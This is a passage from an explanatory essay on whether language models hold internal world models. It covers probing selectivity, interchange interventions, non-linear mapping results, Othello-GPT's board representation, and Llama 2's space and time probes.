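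The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein also try to close this gap. They note that cats cause people to write about cats, and this text shapes a model's activations, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model. A thing need not cause its own representation, either. A fall in air pressure causes both a storm and a barometer's reading, so the reading can represent the coming storm without being caused by it. They decline to say whether the octopus represents the catapult, because the answer depends largely on what is going on inside the octopus, which the story doesn't specify.

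They add that the objection doesn't apply to models such as GPT-4o and Gemini, which process images as well as text. Millière and Buckner report a different view, that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a world model. On this view, the model's training must select internal states for representing the world correctly, as the later training on human ratings does. This seems the better reply, since a model could process millions of photographs and still rely on correlations between pixels and captions.

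Real text also contains more than the second premise implies. Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, then asking it to execute a program. They say it can't, because it has never seen what programs do. Colleagues objected that the code includes *unit tests*, which state the output that a piece of code should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller conceded that these tests provide partial grounding, but only if the developer has equipped the model to recognise and interpret them.

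Telling the model what a unit test is seems unnecessary. If a file states that `add(3, 4)` should return 7, training rewards the model for predicting the 7 either way. Much ordinary writing, such as recipes and match reports, also records a situation together with its outcome.

### A world model by definition

The third premise is correct about the design. Dubois nevertheless argues that every language model is already a world model, and a special case of the kind that LeCun wants. He uses the reinforcement-learning sense of the term, in which a rule T gives the next state for each state and action, and fills it in as follows:

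- a state s is the text so far;
- an action a is the choice of the next token;
- T(s, a) is the text s with the token a added to the end.

In the keys example, the state is the prompt ending in "The keys are now on the", the action is "shelf", and the new state is the same prompt with "shelf" at the end.

This definition makes the claim trivial. The only world in it is the text, and the only law of that world is that a token stays where one puts it. An untrained transformer with random weights satisfies the definition perfectly, and so does a program that picks words at random, though neither has any information about Ann's keys. Dubois acknowledges that the transition is trivial and that all the content lies in the *policy*, the part that selects the next token. But the critics dispute precisely whether the policy uses a model of the situation. In a footnote to his 2025 essay, Marcus had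 already warned that a broad enough reading of "state" might let any sort of model count.

Dubois's better reply to LeCun doesn't depend on the definition. A network whose inputs and outputs are tokens may still represent states of the world in its activations. Dubois also describes designs between next-token prediction and JEPA. One of them, NextLat, trains a transformer to predict its own next internal state and can still learn from ordinary text, so training on text doesn't rule out predicting abstract states. Data becomes much scarcer when training requires records of an action and its result. He estimates that about 10<sup>9</sup> such samples are available, compared with 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of internet text. He agrees with LeCun that planning with a full model of how actions change the world is beyond current language models.

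### Predicting well without a world model

Inferring a world model from good predictions is equally wrong. *Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* (2026) argues that language models acquire part of the human world model because people with that model wrote the training text. This is plausible, but part of the evidence is behavioural. When asked to predict the results of neuroscience studies, language models averaged 81.4% and human experts 63.4%. The paper treats this as a possible sign that the models' world model works the way ours does, but the 18-point gap could just as well indicate that the models do something different from us.

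Predicting something accurately does not require knowing why it happens. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of the planets accurately decades before Isaac Newton explained their motion, as MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) points out. Newton's laws also covered cannonballs and tides, which Kepler's did not. Similarly, a model that navigated Manhattan well did much worse once researchers blocked 1% of the streets, according to Quanta Magazine.

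The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a giant database of possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner point out that language models differ from this machine because they have a limited capacity to memorise and do produce new text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible sequences of twenty tokens, roughly the length of the keys prompt, and no computer could store a reply to each. A language model has to compress what it learns. It could do so with a model of the situation, many overlapping heuristics or a mixture of the two.

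Recent results in mathematics leave the same options open. In October 2026, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Nobody had written that proof before, so the models can't have copied it. Marcus's 2025 statement that everything language models do is "through mimicry" now looks untenable, as does the expectation that they would fail whenever a task called for new reasoning. But much of mathematics can be done through form alone. The proof-checking program Lean can verify a proof without any information about waves, and a system that writes such proofs may or may not have an internal model of anything outside the symbols.

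## The black-box objection

The second claim in this dispute is that looking inside a language model can't show whether it contains a world model, because language models are black boxes. People use "black box" for at least three different complaints: outsiders can't inspect the most widely used models, nobody can explain the numbers inside them, and any explanation researchers find may be their own projection.

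### Access, explanation and projection

The complaint about access is true only for outsiders studying certain models. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret, so outsiders see only the output. But the companies' own researchers can record every activation, and anyone can do the same with models whose weights are public, such as CodeLlama. Because of the secrecy, independent researchers often study smaller or older models, and their findings may not apply to the models most people use.

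When Anthropic announced its study of Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, it wrote that opening the black box "doesn't necessarily help", because the model's internal state is a long list of numbers without a clear meaning. Still, Beckmann and Queloz point out that researchers can measure, repeat and alter what happens in a language model far more fully than what happens in a brain. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask readers to imagine neuroscientists with unlimited access of this kind to brains. Many philosophers and scientists have argued that even these neuroscientists would be far from explaining thought.

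Access is therefore not enough, but nobody has to explain a whole model at once. Even if developers don't understand their own models, as Amodei admits, someone could have found where a particular model stores the location of the keys.

Projection is a more serious worry because better access doesn't remove it. People are quick to see familiar patterns, and may read human concepts into a structure that has none. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares interpreting a network to first contact with speakers of an unknown language, where a word that seems to mean "cold" might refer to temperature, discomfort or something metaphorical.

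In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The standard analysis made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for an untrained transformer with random weights. A simple probe could use its activations to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence from a film review was positive. Sparse autoencoders also find meaningful-looking features in transformers with random weights.

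### The denial needs evidence too

None of these complaints supports the claim that language models have no world model. People who can't look inside Claude can't know that something is missing from it. If nobody can explain the numbers inside a model, nobody can rule out that some of them encode a map of Paris. And if every explanation is a projection, so is the claim that the model has only word statistics, because people who expect to find only statistics may be just as prone to seeing what they expect.

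A sceptic could reply that those who assert a world model bear the burden of proof, and that until they meet it we should prefer the simplest explanation. That is a good reason to withhold belief, but it doesn't justify Marcus's outright denial. It also isn't obvious which explanation is simpler. Pattern matching is simple to state as an explanation, but a network that works that way may need a very long list of patterns. Beckmann and Queloz note that a network's internal complexity typically falls when it switches from memorised answers to a general method, as Nanda's did with modular addition.

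Researchers sometimes find good evidence that a model lacks a structure. Tang and colleagues, for example, found evidence that CodeLlama keeps no running inventory of the boxes. But anyone who cites this result accepts that researchers can learn something by looking inside a model.

### What behaviour leaves open

A 2023 Microsoft study credited GPT-4 with "sparks" of general intelligence because of its answers to difficult and unusual prompts. Grzankowski (2024) criticises the study in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*. When a child or a crow passes a test of intelligence, we have other reasons to think something like human thought is responsible, since their brains resemble ours and share an evolutionary history with ours. We have no such reasons for GPT-4, which learned from an enormous amount of human writing and could be a very good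 mimic.

Grzankowski's example of mimicry is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to answer sums by tapping a hoof. Investigators questioned him with and without blinkers, with and without his handler, and with questioners who did or didn't know the answer. Hans did well only when the questioner knew the answer, because he was responding to unintended cues. The case shows that right answers can come from the wrong process, and that good behavioural tests can reveal this without an examination of the internal mechanism.

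Such tests work when the rival explanations predict different answers somewhere. Sometimes they don't. Here are two programs for calculating a × (b + c):

- Program A adds b and c, then multiplies the sum by a.
- Program B multiplies a by b and a by c, then adds the two products.

To work out 2 × (3 + 5), Program A first computes 8, while Program B first computes 6 and 10. Both get 16, and they will agree on every other sum, so no list of questions and answers can reveal which program is running. Similarly, a model that updates a record of the keys after each sentence could give the same answers as one that searches back through the text when the question comes. Examining a model's internals can distinguish these cases. It can also show that a conclusion drawn from behaviour was wrong, as it did for one network whose errors had suggested a broken map.

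### What a probe shows

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property. It doesn't show that the network computed the property, because a powerful enough probe can compute it from that information.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Dog" might get tag 17 wherever it appeared, and "ran" tag 3. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two scores:

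selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes score similarly well on the real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on nonsense tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about what ELMo represents.

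The other standard control is a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang used untrained layers in place of the ones in which ELMo combines words. A linear probe's accuracy on the real tags was almost the same, at 96.3% on the untrained layers and 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained layers and 31.4 for the trained one, which suggests that the probe relied much more on memorised words in the untrained network.

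Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on random ones, can mislead. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model itself. The probe scored about 74% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests indicated the opposite. Accuracy on random tags measures the probe alone only if the model being probed does not contribute to it.

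The control is much more convincing when the property depends on a whole sequence, as the location of the keys does, because a probe can't then succeed by memorising words. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes networks trained on small symbolic tasks, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. Its control probes were trained on labels from other sequences. On the odd-or-even task, they scored within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. The real probes' accuracy therefore clearly comes from information in the network's activations rather than from memorisation by the probe.

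Even a perfect, selective probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. Joshi and colleagues give the example of activations that predict whether a model will refuse a request. An earlier concept, perhaps that the request mentions a weapon, might cause both the activations and the refusal, in which case changing the activations would not change what the model does. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

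### Replacing one activation with another

An *interchange intervention* sets part of a network to the value it would have had for a different input. Suppose that a language model correctly answers 16 to 2 × (3 + 5), and researchers think that a certain activation holds the inner sum, 8. They proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on 3 × (2 + 1) and record the same activation, which should now hold 3.
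2. Run the model on 2 × (3 + 5) again, but replace the activation with the recorded one.
3. Let the rest of the model run as usual and read the answer.

If the researchers are right, the model now multiplies 2 by 3 and answers 6. This is a risky prediction because 6 isn't the correct answer to either prompt. Other hypotheses about the activation predict other answers:

| What the activation holds | Answer after the replacement |
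|---|---|
| The inner sum | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| The number before the bracket | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| The second product in Program B | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| The final answer | 9 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 16 |

One success might be luck, so researchers repeat the procedure with many pairs of prompts. They report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of replacements that produce the predicted answer. A replacement can also fail even though the activation holds the inner sum, because the model may store a second copy elsewhere that keeps the answer at 16. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this kind of redundancy among the reasons interventions can mislead.

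Researchers must also decide which part of the activations to replace. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that learned to detect whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. The natural hypothesis is that it computes whether each pair matches, then compares the results. No group of neurons passed the interchange test for this hypothesis, but when researchers rotated the activation space to look along different directions, they found parts that did. The rule that assigns combinations of activations to steps in the hypothesis is called a *mapping*, and here it was linear.

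### A mapping that finds almost anything

Concepts need not lie along straight directions, so it might seem better to allow more flexible mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this goes badly wrong. With no limit on how complicated the mapping can be, every algorithm for a task has a mapping that makes it pass the interchange test perfectly in every network that meets five conditions:

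- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer preserves the differences between inputs, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one set of activations that would produce it.
- The network is large enough, and has its layers in a suitable order, to accommodate the steps of the algorithm.
- The network performs the task correctly.

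Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models roughly meet the conditions on layers, though exceptions exist.

Program B shows how a mapping can find something that isn't there in any ordinary sense. Program B never adds 3 and 5. Suppose that its activations hold the number before the bracket, a = 2, and the two products, p = 6 and q = 10. A researcher who is determined to find the inner sum can define it as

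inner sum = (p + q) / a = (6 + 10) / 2 = 8

To replace this 8 with the 3 from the other prompt, the mapping leaves a and p alone and solves for q:

q = 3 × 2 − 6 = 0

Program B then adds 6 and 0 and answers 6, as the hypothesis predicts. The test succeeds because the mapping did the division and set q to a value that would give the right result. The proof uses the same freedom in a more extreme way. If every input produces different activations, a sufficiently complicated mapping can identify the input from them and calculate any intermediate value that the algorithm requires.

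The experiments went further than the proof, because they included networks that couldn't perform the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm records the order of the names, then uses that order to choose between them. Sutter and colleagues looked for this algorithm in Pythia, a family of open language models. Of the four sizes they tried, only the two largest had learned the task. With a flexible enough mapping, they reached 100% interchange accuracy even on models with random weights.

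This argument is much better than the complaint that the numbers are hard to read, because it applies to interventions, which many researchers had hoped would avoid the weaknesses of probes. But it doesn't support those who deny world models, because without limits on the mapping, the same network would contain both an algorithm that tracks the situation and any set of heuristics that gives the same answers.

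### Simple mappings and new cases

Geiger and colleagues link the result to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost anything computes almost everything if computing only requires some way of matching a system's physical states to a program's steps. Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, even a contrived mapping shows that a network implements an algorithm, because the mapping lets someone control the output. But they deny that every such mapping explains much. A good explanation should predict what the system will do in cases beyond those used to construct it.

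This requirement exposes many contrived mappings. Suppose researchers test Program B only on prompts that begin with 2. They could then use p + q, which is always twice the inner sum, and pass every test with a simple linear mapping. The mapping would fail the first time they used an activation recorded from a prompt that begins with 3. For 3 × (2 + 1), p + q is 9. Putting that total into the run on 2 × (3 + 5) produces the answer 9, but the hypothesis predicts 2 × 3 = 6.

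Sutter and colleagues saw a similar failure in their own experiment, where interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences contained different names from those used to fit the mapping. Flexible mappings had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so a fair test has to change something that the supposed algorithm should ignore. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which linear mappings passed a test of this kind. A language model had to judge whether a price lay between two others, and the mappings helped predict whether it would still succeed when the currency changed, for example from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

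The other reply is to restrict the allowed mappings in advance, usually to linear ones. This restriction has some independent justification, since the next layer of a network can easily read a concept stored along a direction. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments with the largest Pythia model, linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, roughly as the model became able to do the task. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a variable of this kind non-linearly, although researchers have found small recurrent networks that do.

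But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify their inclination to trust the linear results. Their linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even linear mappings can partly learn the task themselves. Allowing only linear mappings might also miss real structure that is nonlinear. Linearity is therefore a reasonable working assumption, but it does not replace testing new cases.

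An *explicit* world model must also be an identifiable component. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that a network and an algorithm can agree perfectly under matching interventions without that agreement revealing where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. Researchers also have to assign each variable a separate part of the activations, rotating the activations first if necessary, and show that replacing that part has the predicted effect.

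For the keys prompt, researchers could fit a linear mapping to stories about keys, drawers and shelves, and check that the same procedure finds nothing comparable in a network with random weights. They could then apply the mapping, unchanged, to a story in which someone moves a photo from a basket to a bag. If replacing the supposed location still changed the model's answer as predicted, "projection" would be a poor explanation of the result.

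## Boards, maps, dates and situations found inside trained models

Researchers have tried most of these tests on Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Marcus says that training doesn't give language models a world model, with Othello-GPT as the one possible exception.

### A network trained on moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, with four discs already in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. If Black opens at E3, White replies at D3 and Black plays C5, the centre of the board looks like this:

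| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | empty | white | black |
| 4 | empty | black | black |
| 5 | black | black | black |

The disc on D4 has turned from black to white and back, although D4 never appears in the list of moves. White can now legally play D6, F3 or F5, and these options depend on the colours of discs like the one on D4.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a sequence of tokens, one for the square played on each move. The researchers gave the network no information about the board, which squares were adjacent or the two players taking turns. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that opened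 at C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. In games it had never seen, this copy predicted illegal moves 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The error rates below are ranges across the eight layers:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
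|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7–28.9% | 25.4–26.4% |
| Trained on human tournament games | 23.6–24.3% | 9.4–12.8% |
| Trained on generated games | 20.4–23.1% | 1.7–11.3% |

Linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the random one. Nonlinear probes did far better, but their success is harder to interpret because the probe itself might compute the board from a compressed record of the moves. Mitchell recalls being unimpressed for this reason in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. Nonlinear probes failed on the random network, which partly addresses the objection, but a trained network could still store the moves in a form that makes the board easier for a probe to compute, without computing the board itself.

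The better evidence came from editing the board inside the network. Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one disc changed colour, left everything else alone and looked at the predicted moves. Suppose they change E4 from black to white in the position above. F5 is then no longer legal, while C4, C6, E2 and E6 become legal. A network that uses its internal board should change its predictions to match, even though it received the same list of moves.

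Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers draw on unedited information from earlier moves. In one example, the next layer restored the disc's original colour, and the new colour persisted only after the researchers repeated the edit in later layers. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each missing legal move and each illegal move as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

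In a repeat of the test on 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The training games were all legal, so the network can't have been matching these positions to games it had seen.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because the researchers trained them to detect the wrong property. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network to classify each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. Guessing the most common contents of each square at each stage of the game would give 61.8%.

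A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be 1 if the current player is Black and −1 if it is White. With 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one,

colour = m × p

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, u × m + v × p + w, and check whether it is positive, so it can't multiply m by p. A disc is black when m and p are both 1 or both −1, so the sum must be positive in both cases. Adding the two sums gives 2w, so w must be positive. A disc is white when m and p have opposite signs, so the sum must be negative in both of those cases. Adding these two sums also gives 2w, so w must be negative. No weights can satisfy both requirements, so a linear probe for colour would fail even if the network stored m and p clearly.

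Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers risk projecting their own preconceptions onto a network. Othello has the same rules for both players, so "mine" and "yours" suit a network that has to predict the next move better than black and white, which seem the natural categories to someone looking at a board. Researchers nearly missed this simple structure because they had described it in the wrong terms, whereas the sceptic's usual worry is that projection will lead them to find structure that isn't there.

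The new directions also made editing much easier. Adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream changed a disc's owner and reduced average errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the earlier, more complicated method. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc and reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

The researchers also traced part of how the network computes the board state. A square is no longer empty once its token has appeared, so attention only has to pass on which squares have been played. After the first layer's attention step, a linear probe could already tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Computing who owns each disc took several more layers. Some attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step, attended only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's.

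The internal board does not explain everything Othello-GPT does. From about the middle of the game, the network often had the full set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. This was still true when Nanda and colleagues checked only for the squares that made those moves legal, instead of the full board. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut could work well. But editing the internal board still worked in the second half of the game, where it reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network seems to use both the board and some other method.

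### A bag of heuristics

In 2024, a group of student researchers in a training programme that Nanda had created published a blog post titled *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*. They agreed that the network's activations encode the board, but they questioned how it gets there. According to Mitchell, they found many neurons that seemed to apply rules to small parts of the board. One neuron's rule was roughly:

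> If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".

The real rule of Othello depends on who owns the discs on B4 and C4, but this neuron ignores that. Another neuron marks B4 as empty if B4's token has not appeared before A4's. Individual rules are sometimes wrong or contradict each other, but together they nearly always give the right board. The students conjectured that the network combines many such rules "rather than implementing a crisp algorithm with a short description length".

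Mitchell takes this seriously, although Nanda's results impressed her and she tried and failed to disprove them. She compares Othello-GPT to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions using circles that moved on other circles, rather than to an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. A person who understands Othello could play on a 10 × 10 board straight away, but a collection of rules about particular squares would help little there.

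This is a good objection to calling Othello-GPT's model compact or general, but not to saying that it represents the board. Unlike heuristics in the usual sense, these rules produce a representation of the board that later layers use. If the network used rules of thumb to predict moves directly from the game's earlier moves, we would have no reason to expect that editing a single disc in its activations would change the predicted legal moves in exactly the right way, especially on a board that no legal game could produce.

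The design of the network also makes a method like this likely. A person following a game updates the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer can't apply these updates one after another unless it has as many layers as the game has moves, which can be 60. Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it has to work out the effects of many moves at once. Even a network like this that tracks the board very well would probably use many local rules in parallel.

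Whether Othello-GPT has a world model depends on the definition. It has an explicit one in the learned sense, because it uses an identifiable internal structure that mirrors the current board to predict moves. It probably doesn't have one by Mitchell's stricter definition, because nobody has found a compressed version of the rules that the network could apply to a new board.

### Retests and other games

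A high probe score can exaggerate how much of the board a network has computed. After the three moves in the example above, a program that placed every disc and never flipped any would get 62 of the 64 squares right, missing only D5 and E4. Its accuracy would fall as the game went on, but it is still a much tougher baseline than random guessing. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) used such a baseline to recheck the original network, counting only accuracy above it as evidence that the network had worked out the flips. The claim that the network has a world model held up, most strongly for "mine" and "yours".

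The same recheck found that 99.94% of the network's predictions were legal, compared with 98.67% just after a player had to pass for lack of a legal move. The list of moves doesn't include passes, so a network that counted tokens to determine whose turn it was would pick the wrong player after a pass.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Every model trained on the full set of generated games gave an illegal move as its top prediction less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was about 3% to 6%. Models first trained on ordinary text generally did no better than models trained on Othello from scratch.

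Yuan and Søgaard compared the models' activations with one another instead of using probes or interventions. A linear mapping brought the activations of different models into close agreement, with similarity scores of about 73% to 97% for the generated games. They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, but it seems weaker for two reasons. Models trained on the same moves might agree about many things other than the board. Also, the models used for this comparison were trained on only 20,000 games and predicted illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time on the generated games. If models that play this badly already have similar activations, the similarity can't show that they track the board accurately.

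In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) extended the setting to more than one game. They trained eight-layer transformers on either 20 million sequences from a single game or 40 million from a mixture of games. The mixture makes it possible to study how one network handles several sets of rules. Sparse autoencoders have had less success than probes with the original network. They found only 9 of 180 board-state features, according to the title of a report listed in *From States to Dynamics* (2026).

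Researchers have found similar representations in transformers trained on chess games and on simple mazes, though Mitchell suspects that large collections of heuristics may be responsible there too. A 2021 study, which found that a chess model's predictions seemed to track the state of the board, inspired the work on Othello.

A network may also represent the board but make little use of it when predicting moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested board-game models with sequences designed to make them predict illegal moves. Sequences chosen to cause errors in the board probe were not effective at this, and training a network together with a board probe barely improved its moves. The probed board was also more accurate than the network's predictions. The board information therefore seems to have had only a weak causal effect on the output. Such a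 network could make mistakes that suggest a broken map, as the Manhattan taxi model did, even though its activations contain a better map that it largely doesn't use.

These are all small models of closed games. Othello-GPT has about 25 million weights, roughly a thousandth as many as a modest language model today, and its world is 64 squares with fixed rules. Every token it sees is a move that changes the board, whereas most sentences in ordinary text leave nearly everything in the world unchanged. Othello-GPT refutes the claim that training on sequences can't produce an explicit world model, but we can't tell from it whether training on ordinary text has produced one.

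### Places and dates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a geographic map in Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. They gave the models tens of thousands of names, such as "Los Angeles" or "Caspian Sea", and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name. A linear probe trained on those activations predicted the places' latitude and longitude. Other probes predicted when historical figures died, when songs, films and books came out, and when the *New York Times* printed certain headlines.

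They scored the probes on names left out of the probes' training, using

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always gives the average answer scores 0. For places around the world, the linear probe scored 0.911 on the largest model, which has 70 billion weights. A nonlinear probe scored 0.926, so the added complexity helped very little. On the smallest model, with 7 billion weights, the linear probe scored 0.881.

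However, a probe could score well even if the model had no map. If Llama 2 stored only which country each place is in, with a separate direction for each country, the probe could learn to give 46° north for anywhere in France and 36° for anywhere in Japan. Paris, at about 49°, and Marseille, at about 43°, would both come out at 46°, which is a small error on the scale of the world. The probe would have learned the map from the real coordinates used to train it, using only the country information stored in the model.

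Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with one country missing and tested them on that country. In the example, a probe that had never seen a French place would have no latitude to attach to "France". They did the same with states, boroughs, centuries, decades and years. Their measure here is the share of other names whose predicted positions are closer to the true spot than the name's own prediction, so 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for the largest model:

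| What the probe predicts | R², linear probe | Error, ordinary test | Error, whole block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

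The probe's accuracy on dates barely changes in this test. The world map gets noticeably worse but stays well above chance, while the map of New York nearly disappears. When a country was missing from the probe's training data, the probe tended to place it in the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark count this as weak evidence that the model has its own map and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude. They acknowledge that the model might instead have a hierarchy of features for membership in regions larger and smaller than countries. That would make the map coarse, but features such as "southern Europe" and "near the coast" would still give some information about where a place is.

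It is less certain whether Llama 2 uses the map. The researchers looked for single neurons whose weights resembled the probes' directions, and found some that tracked positions or dates for every kind of name they had tested. They then fixed one such "time neuron" in the 7-billion-weight model at various values while the model completed sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19". This could change the decade the model predicted. Setting a "space neuron" to zero worsened predictions most where the text was about to give a place's climate type, which makes sense because climate depends partly on latitude. When they set another to zero, one of the worst errors was failing to write "Europe" after a description of Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes there.

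A few neurons related to place and time affect what the model writes. Gurnee and Tegmark did not move a city on the internal map and check whether the model's answers about distances, neighbours and directions all changed to match. They say they conjecture, but do not show, that their findings belong to a larger causal world model.

### Beakers and rooms

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) studied information that a model has to get from the text it is reading, such as the location of Ann's keys, rather than general knowledge it can store in its weights, such as the location of a city. They further trained two language models, BART and T5, on two kinds of text. In Alchemy, a passage lists the contents of several beakers of coloured liquid, then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain them. TextWorld is a text adventure with rooms,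 doors and containers. If a chest holds only a key and the player takes it, the chest becomes empty, though the text never states this.

A linear probe then had to recover the state of each object after the last instruction. For a beaker, it read only the tokens that had first described that beaker, before any pouring. The following figures give the percentage of cases in which the probe got everything right, either for one object (or pair of objects) or for the whole scene:

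| | Alchemy, one beaker | Alchemy, whole scene | TextWorld, one object or pair | TextWorld, whole scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Network with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

The 75.5% for single beakers is only 12.8 points above the 62.7% that a program would get by ignoring every instruction, because most beakers don't change. The scores for whole scenes are more informative. T5 clearly encodes some of the changes, but it usually gets at least one beaker in a scene wrong. Most of the benefit came from the models' original training on general text. Without it, the best score for a whole Alchemy scene was 1.5%.

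To test whether the models use the information about beakers in their activations, the researchers wrote two versions of a story, one in which someone empties the first beaker and one in which someone empties the second. They then took the activations from the first story and replaced the second beaker's activations with those from the second story. The combination matches no text the model read, but if the activations hold the beakers' states, both beakers should now be empty, and T5 should stop writing instructions to pour from either. With the combined activations, 75.4% of T5's instructions made sense for two empty beakers, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original stories. For BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

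That is good evidence that the models use their internal record, though only for Alchemy and only for emptying beakers. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) disputes the broader conclusion, reporting that an evaluation based on the models' predictions gave contrary results. Li, Nye and Andreas had left open whether a model's mistakes come from mistakes in its internal record. Both findings can be right if the models keep a partial record and use it unreliably.

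In BART and T5, the activations at the words "the first beaker has 2 green" can carry information about what happens to the beaker later. This is possible because the part of the model that reads the passage lets every token draw on the whole text, including what comes after it. Current chatbots are built on models in which information flows only forwards, so the activations at an early word can't reflect later events. This may be part of the reason Tang and colleagues found no running inventory in CodeLlama. Such a model has to either record changes at later tokens or work out the answer at the end.

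### Above, left and behind

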